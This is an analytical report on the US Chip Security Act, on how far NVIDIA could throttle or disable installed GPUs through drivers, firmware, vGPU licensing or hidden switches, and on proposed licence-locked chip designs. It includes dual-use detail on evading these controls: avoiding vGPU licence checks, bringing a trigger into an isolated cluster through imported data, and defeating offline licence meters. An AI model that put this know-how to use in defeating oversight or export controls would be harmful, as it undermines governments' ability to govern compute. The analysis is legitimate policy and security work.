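In every version, the requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover chips that a company installed before the rules took effect and keeps using in the same building for the same purpose.

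Chips in an old stockpile would come under the requirement if they were sold or moved across a border. Export law treats a change of end user or end use as an in-country transfer, so selling used chips to another local company would trigger the requirement. Shipping them to a subsidiary in another country would too, and a chip sent to the United States for repair would count as a new export on its way back. After a cutoff, an owner might want used chips as spares, but the rules would make trading them legally riskier, at least for sellers who worry about American penalties.

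Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce did not have to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism. In the June text, that exception instead covers a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". The new wording allows a check that uses hardware already in the chip, such as its security processor, without physical changes. This spares Nvidia the cost and delay of a new design. Any location check would therefore probably be software or firmware, which Nvidia could also offer for compatible chips it sold years ago.

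The bill would not require owners of those older chips to install the location-check code. But Nvidia might include the code in an ordinary driver release, and owners who installed the release for its security fixes could then get the location check too. The hardware limit has the same weakness as the kill-switch clause, because it is also part of the rule of construction. It covers only location verification, not physical features for disabling a chip.

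One power in the bill could apply to chips already installed. The secretary may verify the ownership and location of a product that "has been exported", and may keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. The May 2025 bill included the same power, but it let the secretary demand information for the record only from holders of export licences or other authorisations. Under the US House amendment of June 2026, the secretary could demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing chips that are being exported. The US government would know more about foreign stockpiles, but this power would not let it control any chip.

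The June text provides for a report rather than a shutdown when a check fails. If a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations, after a reasonable time for repairs, Commerce's final rule may require someone to notify BIS. The chip would keep running in the meantime. BIS could investigate, penalise a company that had broken the rules, or refuse the buyer's next licence. A buyer who depends on regular deliveries might be hurt more by losing the next licence than by losing a few chips, but its installed chips would keep working.

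Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could periodically attest that all its chips were accounted for and under its continuous control. A Malaysian company could do so only if the secretary judged it reliable. Otherwise it might have to admit inspectors or accept a ping-based check, the signal-timing method Foster had in mind.

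The bill lets Commerce choose between on-site audits and pings, and that choice could affect an owner's exposure to remote commands more than anything in the kill-switch clause. A ping needs an outside connection, so the owner of an isolated data centre would have to open one and give up some of the protection that isolation offers. An inspector can audit the site without one, and the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, points to on-site audits as a way for the bill to accommodate offline deployments.

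### The arguments over tracking

Supporters first point to evidence of smuggling. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "if we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that they will not reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, once claimed that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). His admission strengthens the case for checking where chips go, but not for any particular method.

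Cotton's bill also described a possible benefit to foreign buyers. According to its opening statement, better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to partners. Huizenga's June text has the secretary recommend such changes but does not grant any, so buyers would have to accept the checks first, with no guarantee of easier terms later.

The chip industry mainly objects that the tracking technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and chip trade associations argued that the technology needed years more review and that companies should first validate it "at a global deployment scale".

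The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22 because the associations were opposing the deployment that would produce the evidence. It said that working prototypes already ran on H100s, and that Nvidia itself had described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". It also argued that adding location would take little technical change, since chips already transmit data on temperature and power use. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because in many data centres those readings go to the owner's monitoring software, while a location check is useful to a regulator only if the result is sent outside the data centre.

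Foster says that Nvidia was more confident in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026, he said that the company's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarised the interview, reported that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster sponsors the bill and gains from the claim, so his word alone is weak evidence, but the remark is consistent with what the CAIS Action Fund quotes from Nvidia and with the company's products. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States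 to adopt the software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The trade association and Foster may both be right, because they seem to mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia's engineers could probably write software that reports a chip's location. Making that software reliable is harder when a smuggler owns the server and wants it to report a false location, and a prototype tested on a few machines with cooperative owners would not prove much about that. The industry's objection was strongest against the original bill, which had a 180-day deadline and whose only requirement was location verification. It is weaker against the June text, because Commerce could require audits wherever electronic checks were not ready. Whatever Nvidia told Foster concerned tracking, so it is not evidence that the company can switch off a chip.

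The cybersecurity objection is harder to answer. Reber's warning that hackers could exploit a kill switch also applies to tracking, though less strongly, because software that only answers location requests can do less harm. But it still adds code that runs close to the hardware and communicates with a server outside the owner's control. Supporters can reply that Commerce would have to study any new vulnerabilities and "prioritize" reducing cybersecurity risk when it developed enhancements. That requirement wouldn't guarantee security, however, and the June text allows some loss of it.

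A buyer abroad might worry less about tracking itself than about a later law that builds on it. Once chips have to respond to an outside server, such a law could require any chip that fails to respond to stop working. The bill's history gives this worry some support. The original version planned for tracking first and possible changes to functionality afterwards, and Foster is already preparing the operating-licence bill. However, Congress has moved away from disabling functions in this bill since May 2025, and Foster would need to win a new vote.

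Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. Smugglers with enough warning could move chips before an inspector arrived. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The concern about warning seems right, and Commerce could require unannounced inspections in its rules. But these would be more intrusive for honest buyers, who might then prefer a ping.

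### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 the senators leading work on the defence bill planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to Hopper, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that the Chinese government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains.

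Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills, even though its own AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders to demand that the final version include the bills.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

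The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December but expected to within days. Faisal says the chip security part orders Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the flexible approach of the June amendment. The negotiators could still have changed the details. The two most important to a foreign owner are whether the kill-switch clause still depends on the word "direct", and whether the tracking or monitoring requirement still begins only when a chip is exported or changes hands.

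## What a supplier can reach through drivers, firmware and licences

The Chip Security Act would govern future exports, but installed chips already depend on drivers, firmware and licensed software from NVIDIA. NVIDIA can't use most of these to affect a chip unless the owner installs something new. The clearest exception is the software that lets virtual machines share a GPU. If nobody renews its licence, this software slows AI work and can eventually stop it.

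### Drivers

The owner's staff decide when to install a driver, unless they have set a tool to do it automatically. Most AI clusters use Linux, where part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and has almost complete control of the server. A malicious driver could therefore slow a GPU, crash the machine, corrupt results or copy data.

NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver in 2022. Owners of Hopper chips can install either this open version or a closed one, while Blackwell chips work only with the open version. Anyone can read the open code, compile it and look for instructions that contact an outside server. But the libraries that programs use to reach CUDA are closed, and so is the firmware on the chip's management processor. Owners who install the open version cannot disable that firmware, according to NVIDIA's list of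 known issues, updated in November 2026.

Some NVIDIA software does contact the company. The same list includes a Windows driver for virtual GPUs that makes a remote call to an NVIDIA download server. Few AI clusters would use that driver, but the entry is a good reason for owners to test their own drivers. Staff can block all outgoing traffic, record what the driver tries to send, and check that jobs still run. This would quickly expose a driver that needed regular contact with NVIDIA, but not one programmed to act on a particular date.

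An old copy of the ordinary driver should keep working until something else on the server changes. The part of the driver that runs in the kernel has to match the server's Linux kernel, and NVIDIA lists a case in which a graphics driver fails after a kernel upgrade. An owner who stops updating the driver therefore has to stop updating much of the operating system too, which leaves a growing number of security holes unpatched.

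### Firmware

The signature check means that only NVIDIA can write new firmware for its chips, but the check gives the company no way to deliver it, so someone with access to the server still has to load the file.

Since the documented check involves no date, an attacker could try to reinstall an old, validly signed firmware version with a known flaw. Chip makers guard against this with fuses, tiny links on the chip that an electric current can permanently change. The fuses record the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. The open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA's Ampere chips reads a version number from fuses before it picks a signature to present, so those chips evidently have some protection of this kind.

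Rollback protection creates a risk for owners who accept updates. If an update raises the minimum firmware version a chip will load, the owner can't go back to the earlier firmware, even with a copy of it. A cautious owner could try each update on a few chips first. The other chips would keep their old minimum and still load their current firmware.

NVIDIA packages the management processor's firmware with the driver, so an owner who installs new drivers can't easily refuse new firmware. A restriction in the firmware would also be harder to remove than one in the driver's open-source part, because the owner can't edit the firmware.

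NVIDIA has restricted one kind of computing before, though openly and on a new product. In February 2021 it announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, to stop miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. The limit relied on a check between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. NVIDIA can evidently slow selected work on a customer's chip, but within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

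### What the licence agreements permit

A buyer owns its chips but only licenses the software. NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2024) for CUDA also covers the display driver, so even a data centre without a subscription runs its chips under NVIDIA's terms. The CUDA terms let NVIDIA end the licence if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a country.

Enterprise products have a separate agreement. The May 2026 version lets NVIDIA end a customer's licence, with advance written notice, if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with the law (NVIDIA, 2026). A customer that has broken the terms usually gets 30 days to fix the breach, or five if it has failed to pay, but the agreement provides no such period when the reason is legal compliance. After termination, the customer must promptly stop using the software and destroy every copy, and NVIDIA can demand written certification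 of this. A perpetual licence continues after the paid support that comes with it expires, but NVIDIA can still terminate it to comply with the law.

The export clause requires customers to follow US export law and to obtain any necessary licence before sending products on to someone else. It names several restricted countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not China. The list is not exhaustive, and the clause also covers known military users wherever US trade law restricts them.

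None of these terms can stop a program from running. Termination changes what the customer may lawfully do, but the software on its disks keeps working. If the customer carried on using it, NVIDIA would have to sue, and the agreement specifies Delaware law and the courts of Santa Clara County, California. A multinational bank with American business would probably comply, but a Chinese state laboratory that had bought its chips to survive a cutoff probably would not. Software that stops working without a valid licence would be a greater threat to the laboratory.

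### What happens when no licence server answers

NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets virtual machines share a GPU, enforces its own licence. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. Sharing suits a company whose departments each need part of a chip, or a cloud provider that rents out fractions of chips. The software can also assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which still needs a licence if it uses the vGPU driver.

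NVIDIA's hosted licence service is easier to set up than a server in the customer's own building, but NVIDIA manages it completely and customers cannot restart it. An isolated machine can instead use a licence file on its own disk, without a licence server.

If no licence server responds, the virtual machine starts at full speed and keeps requesting a licence. A sample log in NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* shows failed attempts every 12 to 18 seconds. What happens next depends on the product. The guide covers the products for office and graphics work, while NVIDIA's *Licensing* covers vGPU for Compute, the product for AI.

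| Time since start-up | Office and graphics products | vGPU for Compute |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down | Computing speed drops to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; CUDA stops working | Remains at an idle level |
| When a licence arrives | Full capability returns, though some programs may need restarting | Full capability returns immediately |

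A user's complaint on a forum for Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, matches the timetable. In *Throttled Performance After Set Amount of Time*, the user describes sharing a data-centre GPU between two virtual machines with an unofficial tool. Almost exactly 20 minutes after start-up, the frame rate fell from 60 per second to 15 and stayed there until a restart. The user first suspected overheating, but the GPU had never passed 45°C. NVIDIA's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes a harsher result, which the company does not consider a bug: a program crashed because the software had disabled CUDA on an unlicensed virtual GPU.

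If a virtual machine that already holds a licence loses contact with the hosted service, vGPU for Compute keeps it at full capability for seven days by default. For the graphics products, the guide gives a period of one day. NVIDIA's sample output for the compute product also shows a licence due to expire the next day, so a careful owner would not count on a full week. If NVIDIA stopped answering licence requests, running machines would slow down within about seven days, and any machine that restarted would slow down after only 20 minutes.

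With a licence server on site, the customer could continue until its licence file expired, three years after downloading it. A site that downloaded its file the day before a cutoff would have almost three years left, while one that downloaded it 30 months before the cutoff would have six months. NVIDIA introduced the three-year limit with version 3.4 of the licence server software. Customers who want version 18 or later of the vGPU software have to upgrade the server to at least 3.4 and install a new licence file, so they have to accept an expiry date to get the new features. The date is public, and nothing suggests that NVIDIA meant it as a sanction, but an update could introduce a harsher condition the same way.

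The system also makes it harder to cheat by changing the date. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a virtual machine cannot get a licence if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, so turning back the clock on one machine would not work.

Owners who don't need vGPU can avoid all of this. According to Newsom's *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*, the vGPU for Compute drivers are the only enterprise product that requires the licensing system. Rafay, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, writes that ordinary CUDA work needs no licence even in a virtual machine, provided the machine receives a whole GPU through "passthrough", which bypasses the sharing software. Operators who train one model on a large cluster have little reason to divide its GPUs. A company caught without a licence could reorganise its servers to use whole GPUs, though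 it could no longer share each one flexibly.

NVIDIA can use its vGPU software to cut a GPU's performance on a schedule without sending it a command. But the check that triggers the slowdown runs in software the customer chose to install, whereas under the proposed operating licences, the chip itself would need a licence to run.

### Subscriptions, switches and hosted tools

NVIDIA AI Enterprise is a bundle of AI software and support that the company licenses per GPU. NVIDIA includes a five-year subscription with some versions of the H100 and H200, but the owner has to activate it with the card's serial number. The subscription starts 90 days after the card ships to the server maker, and the customer cannot change the date. A buyer who kept the cards in a warehouse for two years would lose more than a third of the subscription before using them.

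When a subscription lapses, the customer loses support, security fixes and access to the restricted part of NVIDIA's download catalogue. Except for vGPU, software already on the customer's machines should keep running, although the customer no longer has a legal right to use it. A stockpiler would want to activate the subscriptions and download everything early.

NVIDIA also supplies much of the equipment and software that connects the GPUs. Its NMX-M software manages NVLink connections and is offered under a "revocable" per-GPU subscription, which NVIDIA can end to comply with the law. The contract describes no technical shut-off. An update to a switch could do more immediate damage, because switches run their own firmware and a bad version could break the links that a large training job depends on. The owner's main protection is again to delay updates and test them on a small part of the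 cluster.

Contract terms could also complicate repairs. NVIDIA licenses the firmware for particular DGX systems for use only in those systems. An owner who moved parts and their firmware from a broken DGX into another product might breach the licence, even if both worked there.

Tools that run on NVIDIA's servers are the easiest to cut off, because the company only has to close an account. An owner who monitors chips through a hosted service such as Fleet Intelligence would lose the service, but the chips would keep running. The loss would be more serious for a cloud provider that uses Confidential Computing, an optional mode that protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Software usually verifies that a GPU is genuine by comparing signed measurements from the chip with reference values that NVIDIA publishes online, and by confirming that the company has not revoked the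 chip's certificate. If NVIDIA revoked certificates or closed the online service that supplies this information, customers could no longer confirm that their data was protected. Chips in the ordinary mode do not depend on this check.

### Whether the chip could hide a switch

The CAC suspected a hidden feature that NVIDIA's manuals would not mention. Security researchers call a malicious circuit in a chip a hardware trojan. It has a trigger, which detects a rare event, and a payload, which then does the damage. A kill switch would need only a small payload, because stopping the chip's clock would disable the chip.

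Ordinary testing would probably miss a hardware trojan. Engineers can check a chip's response to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and an attacker would choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to produce. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a trojan about as small as a single logic gate, one of a chip's basic building blocks. The trojan stored a little electric charge each time a chosen event occurred and activated only after many repetitions in quick succession. An attacker could then take control of the processor's software.

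Photographing the circuits works better, at least on smaller chips. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany created 40 small mismatches between four chips and their design files. A second team compared electron-microscope images of the chips with the files and found 37 of them. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, which was made on a 28-nanometre process. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and is made on a process several generations newer. Stripping a chip down for imaging also destroys it, so inspectors can examine samples but not the chips the owner will use.

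The German method has a more basic limitation for a buyer who distrusts NVIDIA, because it detects only changes that a factory made to the original design. If NVIDIA's own engineers had added the switch, it would be in the design file too, and the chip would match. The method also requires that file, which a foreign buyer would not normally have.

Even for someone who has the design, checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes it is still an open technical challenge, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 18 experts and studied how rival governments could verify an agreement on AI. For security features built into chips, they call untrusted suppliers a severe challenge and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. A buyer acting alone, without NVIDIA's help, would have a harder job than governments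 that had signed an agreement, which might at least help each other inspect.

A hidden switch could be built entirely in firmware, which already controls the chip's clocks and power supplies. A few extra lines of closed code could stop the chip, and an inspector looking for unusual hardware would find only parts that every GPU needs. Researchers could try to reconstruct the firmware's logic from the compiled file, but this is slow when the file is readable and may be impossible when NVIDIA has encrypted it. NVIDIA's enterprise agreement also forbids customers from decompiling its software.

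In that agreement, NVIDIA warrants that, "to its knowledge", an enterprise software product contains no malicious code at delivery that would make it unusable, including "time bombs" and "disabling code". This goes further than Reber's blog post because a customer could enforce it. But the warranty covers software products, not the chip, and it does not cover code that NVIDIA is unaware of. If the promise proved false, NVIDIA could repair or replace the product or, if neither was practical, end the licence and refund unused fees, which would not restart a cluster that had stopped during a crisis.

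There is also a good argument that the switch does not exist. American companies and government agencies use chips closely related to the H20, so a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger for a switch in the shared Hopper design could use it against the United States. Many engineers would also have to keep the switch secret. The argument is weaker for a switch in firmware written only for the H20, because that switch would put few Americans at risk.

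An inspection could settle the question only by finding a switch. If inspectors took apart 20 H20s and found nothing, they would have ruled out only a crude extra circuit in those 20 chips. The owner still couldn't be sure about better-hidden functions, the firmware or the next shipment. NVIDIA denies that there is a switch and knows far more about the chips than any inspector, but it has an obvious interest in the answer.

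### How a signal could reach an isolated machine

A shutdown command could reach a connected cluster over the internet, but the sender would have to disguise it as ordinary traffic or get it past the firewall. The owner may keep records of network traffic, which would make a large shutdown hard to hide afterwards.

To reach an isolated cluster, someone would have to bring the signal inside, for example on a USB stick with a software update or through a contractor who came to repair a server. A more exotic possibility is that the chip might respond to a certain sequence of numbers, which an attacker could hide in a public dataset or a downloadable AI model. The owner would have to import that file, and the sequence would have to survive processing by the owner's software. This method would be hard to rely on in an emergency, but it means that a cluster whose owner regularly brings in outside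 models is not completely isolated.

A radio signal is less plausible because the chip would need a receiver and an antenna, which would be easier to find than a few lines of code, and the signal would have to get through a building full of metal racks and electrical noise. A factory-set timer would need no signal, but the first chips to reach the set date would begin to expose it.

Stuxnet, a piece of sabotage software, is the best-known example of an attack that crossed an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2009 and 2010, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably entered on removable drives. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, by most accounts, a government's resources. Isolation still makes a remote shutdown much harder and slower, and it limits the entry points to a number the owner can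 manage.

Disconnecting the chips from outside networks limits what the owner can do with them. A laboratory can train models without an outside connection, but a company that answers customers' requests needs one. The company can reduce the risk of remote interference by keeping its GPU servers on an internal network, with no direct route to the internet, and letting only a few other machines pass requests to them.

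### Security flaws that any attacker could use

An attacker may be able to stop a cluster without NVIDIA's cooperation or a hidden switch. Drivers, firmware and management tools all contain mistakes, and a serious one may let an attacker do much of what a malicious update could do. Most data-centre servers also contain a small separate computer that lets staff turn the machine on or off remotely. An attacker who took control of it could use this function to shut down all eight GPUs at once.

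The attacker could be any government or criminal group with enough skill. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They were concerned with attacks on the protection of confidential computations, not attempts to stop a chip, but an attacker could use a weakness in the chip's security for either.

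A cutoff would make the owner's software more vulnerable over time. When NVIDIA fixes a flaw, attackers can find it by comparing the old and new software. An owner who has been cut off may be unable to get the fix and would keep running the flawed version. Even an on-site licence server needs such fixes, which NVIDIA aims to release within 90 days of a flaw being reported. An owner who can't update the software therefore has to rely more on isolation.

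### Connected and isolated clusters after a cutoff

The comparison below assumes that both clusters work normally on the day of the cutoff and that the isolated owner has already copied the software it needs.

| Channel | Connected cluster that updates itself | Isolated cluster on frozen software |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful driver or firmware update | Could install itself within hours of release | Arrives only if someone carries it in and loads it |
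| Ordinary CUDA work on whole GPUs | Continues | Continues |
| vGPU with NVIDIA's hosted licence service | Slows within about seven days if NVIDIA stops the service; 20 minutes after any restart | Cannot use the hosted service |
| vGPU with an on-site licence server | Continues until the licence file expires, at most three years after download | Same |
| Enterprise subscription | Downloads, fixes and support end | Same, but the owner already has copies |
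| Hosted monitoring and other cloud tools | Stop when NVIDIA closes the account | Not in use |
| Hidden switch that needs a command | The command could travel through the network and the server | The command would have to come in with a person, a storage device or imported data |
| Hidden timer | Isolation makes no difference | Same |
| Attack through a security flaw | Easier to reach; the newest flaws stay unrepaired | Harder to reach, but older flaws remain too |

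## Designs for chips that stop without permission

A chip that needs an operating licence stops unless someone keeps renewing it, so nobody has to send a shutdown command. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off. Researchers have published several designs for such chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose this approach to handle chips that are shielded, unconnected and in unknown places. Isolating the data centre would only make renewals harder to deliver.

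In 2024, two American think tanks developed the idea of AI chips that stop working without permission. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The firmware condition could matter to an owner as much as the licence. CNAS wanted to force users to install security fixes, so owners could no longer protect themselves by refusing updates.

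Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, looking for technical features that might exempt a chip from export controls, proposed a design they called "offline licensing". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a GPU under this scheme would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. The RAND team cited Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, which unlocks extra functions in Intel's chips when a customer pays for them. This is good evidence that a chip can check licences, but weaker evidence that the check would survive an attack by a government.

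### How an offline licence works

The scheme needs a licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a way to slow or stop the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that might work. The licence is a small file containing an allowance, one chip's identity number, and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key. The chip therefore needs no secret to check a licence, and would need its own secret key only to prove things to the regulator, such as which firmware it was running or how many licences it had used.

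When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the identity number matches its own, and that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted. These checks stop an owner from forging a licence, sharing one among many chips, or using one twice. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a counter. The counter falls as the chip runs, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does not compute.

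"Offline" means the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of its chips' identity numbers and carry the licence files back in.

The chip has to record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests the same kind of one-way fuses that stop a chip from loading old firmware, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly renewals and more than eight with monthly ones.

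Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no permanent record, but it would be much worse for an owner who feared a cutoff. The owner could save up a year's supply of ordinary licences, unless the regulator demanded proof that the chip had used the old ones before issuing more. The owner could not save up signatures, because the chip would generate each number only when it started, so every restart would need the regulator's cooperation.

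### What a refusal would do to a cluster

Suppose that each licence allows 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in AI training, and a busy chip might average 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The licence then lasts:

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 29 days

Petrie's own example instead counts ticks of the chip's clock and allows 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, the allowance runs out in just under seven days, whether the chip is busy or idle.

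A cluster of 1,024 chips in 128 servers might have no spares and 29-day licences that all started on the same day. If the regulator announces on day 20 that it will not renew them, the owner has nine days to save its work, appeal, or reserve the remaining allowance for the most important jobs. If the renewals fail to arrive without warning, the whole cluster stops at about the same time on day 29, and any training job loses the work done since its last saved copy. Under RAND's version, the chips would keep running at 1% speed and together do the work of about ten.

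Spreading out the renewal dates would only partly limit the disruption. If the dates fell at random, about 35 chips would stop working each day after the refusal. A week later, three-quarters of the chips would still work, but only about one server in nine would have all eight of its chips working. A large training job usually needs every chip assigned to it, so staff would have to keep restarting it on a shrinking cluster. A company answering customers' requests with many small, independent copies of a model would lose capacity more gradually.

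In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. A power cut on the first day of a refusal could therefore stop the whole cluster if the owner has no spares.

### Whether firmware could convert chips already sold

Petrie designed the 2024 version for chips already in use. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists signature checks on firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions, which implies that the chip already has most of the hardware offline licensing needs. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the firmware could reach new and previously sold chips within a year. These estimates were rough, and Petrie made them without access to NVIDIA's internal designs. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has built such firmware, but an H100 that has no licence check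 today might still get one in a later update.

The owner would still have to install the update. Once installed, it would raise the chip's minimum firmware version, so the owner could not go back to an older one. Petrie suggests that governments require installation by law or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and that makers might tie it to the warranty. A company that expects to keep buying from NVIDIA would find these inducements hard to refuse, but a laboratory that has stockpiled chips to survive a cutoff has little reason to accept, and its old firmware would keep working.

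Even on chips that took the update, the lock would probably not hold against a capable government. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access could attack it, for example by tampering with the wires that feed the meter, but expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart apply a harsher test, in which a leading state has the chips and will spend billions of dollars, and controls must make cheating at least 100 times slower or costlier. They judge existing chips "likely insecure" by this standard, partly because the chips do not seem to have been tested extremely rigorously, and they expect better-protected ones to take at least two years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours periodic authorisation, concedes that firmware measures are not meant to provide perfect security.

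A firmware licence would therefore have the most power over companies that obey the rules. It might deter ordinary smugglers, but would be a poor way to disable a rival government's chips.

### The mining limiter as a field test

NVIDIA tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it limited Ethereum mining on chips sold to customers who wanted to break the limit. The company accidentally undid the limit itself, and outsiders later found other ways around it.

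A licence check would be simpler than the limiter in one respect. As Petrie points out, the limiter had to distinguish mining from games and other work, while a licence check only has to verify that the chip may run at all. Miners could disguise their work, but disguising a workload would not help an owner who had no licence.

The accidental release is a more worrying precedent for supporters of licensing. One faulty but validly signed firmware release could let every chip that has not yet updated past it permanently escape the licensing requirement. The miners were hobbyists and small businesses trying to earn more from a graphics card, and a state laboratory would have far better equipment. The limiter is good evidence that NVIDIA can put a throttle on a mass-market product, but it also suggests that such a throttle may not hold.

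### Building the switch into the hardware

Petrie's 2025 design tries to avoid relying on a single mechanism that an attacker could disable. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each with its own counter and licence check. A block would control a trivial but essential function, such as sending a packet of data left or right. If its counter reached zero, the block would stop performing that function and the chip's results would become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

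Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody can add them to a finished chip, so a leading chip designer would have to build them into a new generation, which takes years. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie mainly aims to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and treats resisting a government as a more ambitious goal.

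Each counter would start at zero whenever the chip powered on, and each block would issue a new random number for the authority to sign. Petrie gives the example of daily licences. For each request, the owner of an isolated data centre would have to carry about 10 kilobytes of unreadable numbers out of the building, and Petrie acknowledges that owners might worry about what else those numbers could contain.

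Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would do more than turn a chip on or off. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, and the authorities should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research funder. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor the chip's instructions and data. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secrets and could blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

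The rules could include an operating licence, a cap on the size of a training run, or a ban on connecting certain chips. This flexibility is useful to a regulator who cannot predict which AI systems will be dangerous, but it also means that a buyer's conditions of use could change after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the enclosure might keep staff from reaching the chips for maintenance, and that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

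*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the hardware into new chips, fitting it to existing ones, and changing firmware. Scher and Thiergart think a version fitted beside existing chips could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installers would need physical access to the chips, so a foreign government could not add it from abroad.

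Both FlexHEGs and offline licensing are also meant to help rival governments trust an agreement on AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that FlexHEGs' most distinctive advantages are in international governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" that would let governments halt dangerous AI development, even on chips already in use.

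Checking compliance with an agreement, however, does not require the power to switch chips off. Baker and colleagues propose devices that could be added to existing clusters to record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. They urge caution about any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action.

| Design | Main purpose | Hardware needed | Authors' estimate of readiness | Could existing chips have it? |
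|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS operating licence | Enforcing export controls | Hardened security module in each chip | 18 months to 4 years to harden the hardware | An early version, by firmware |
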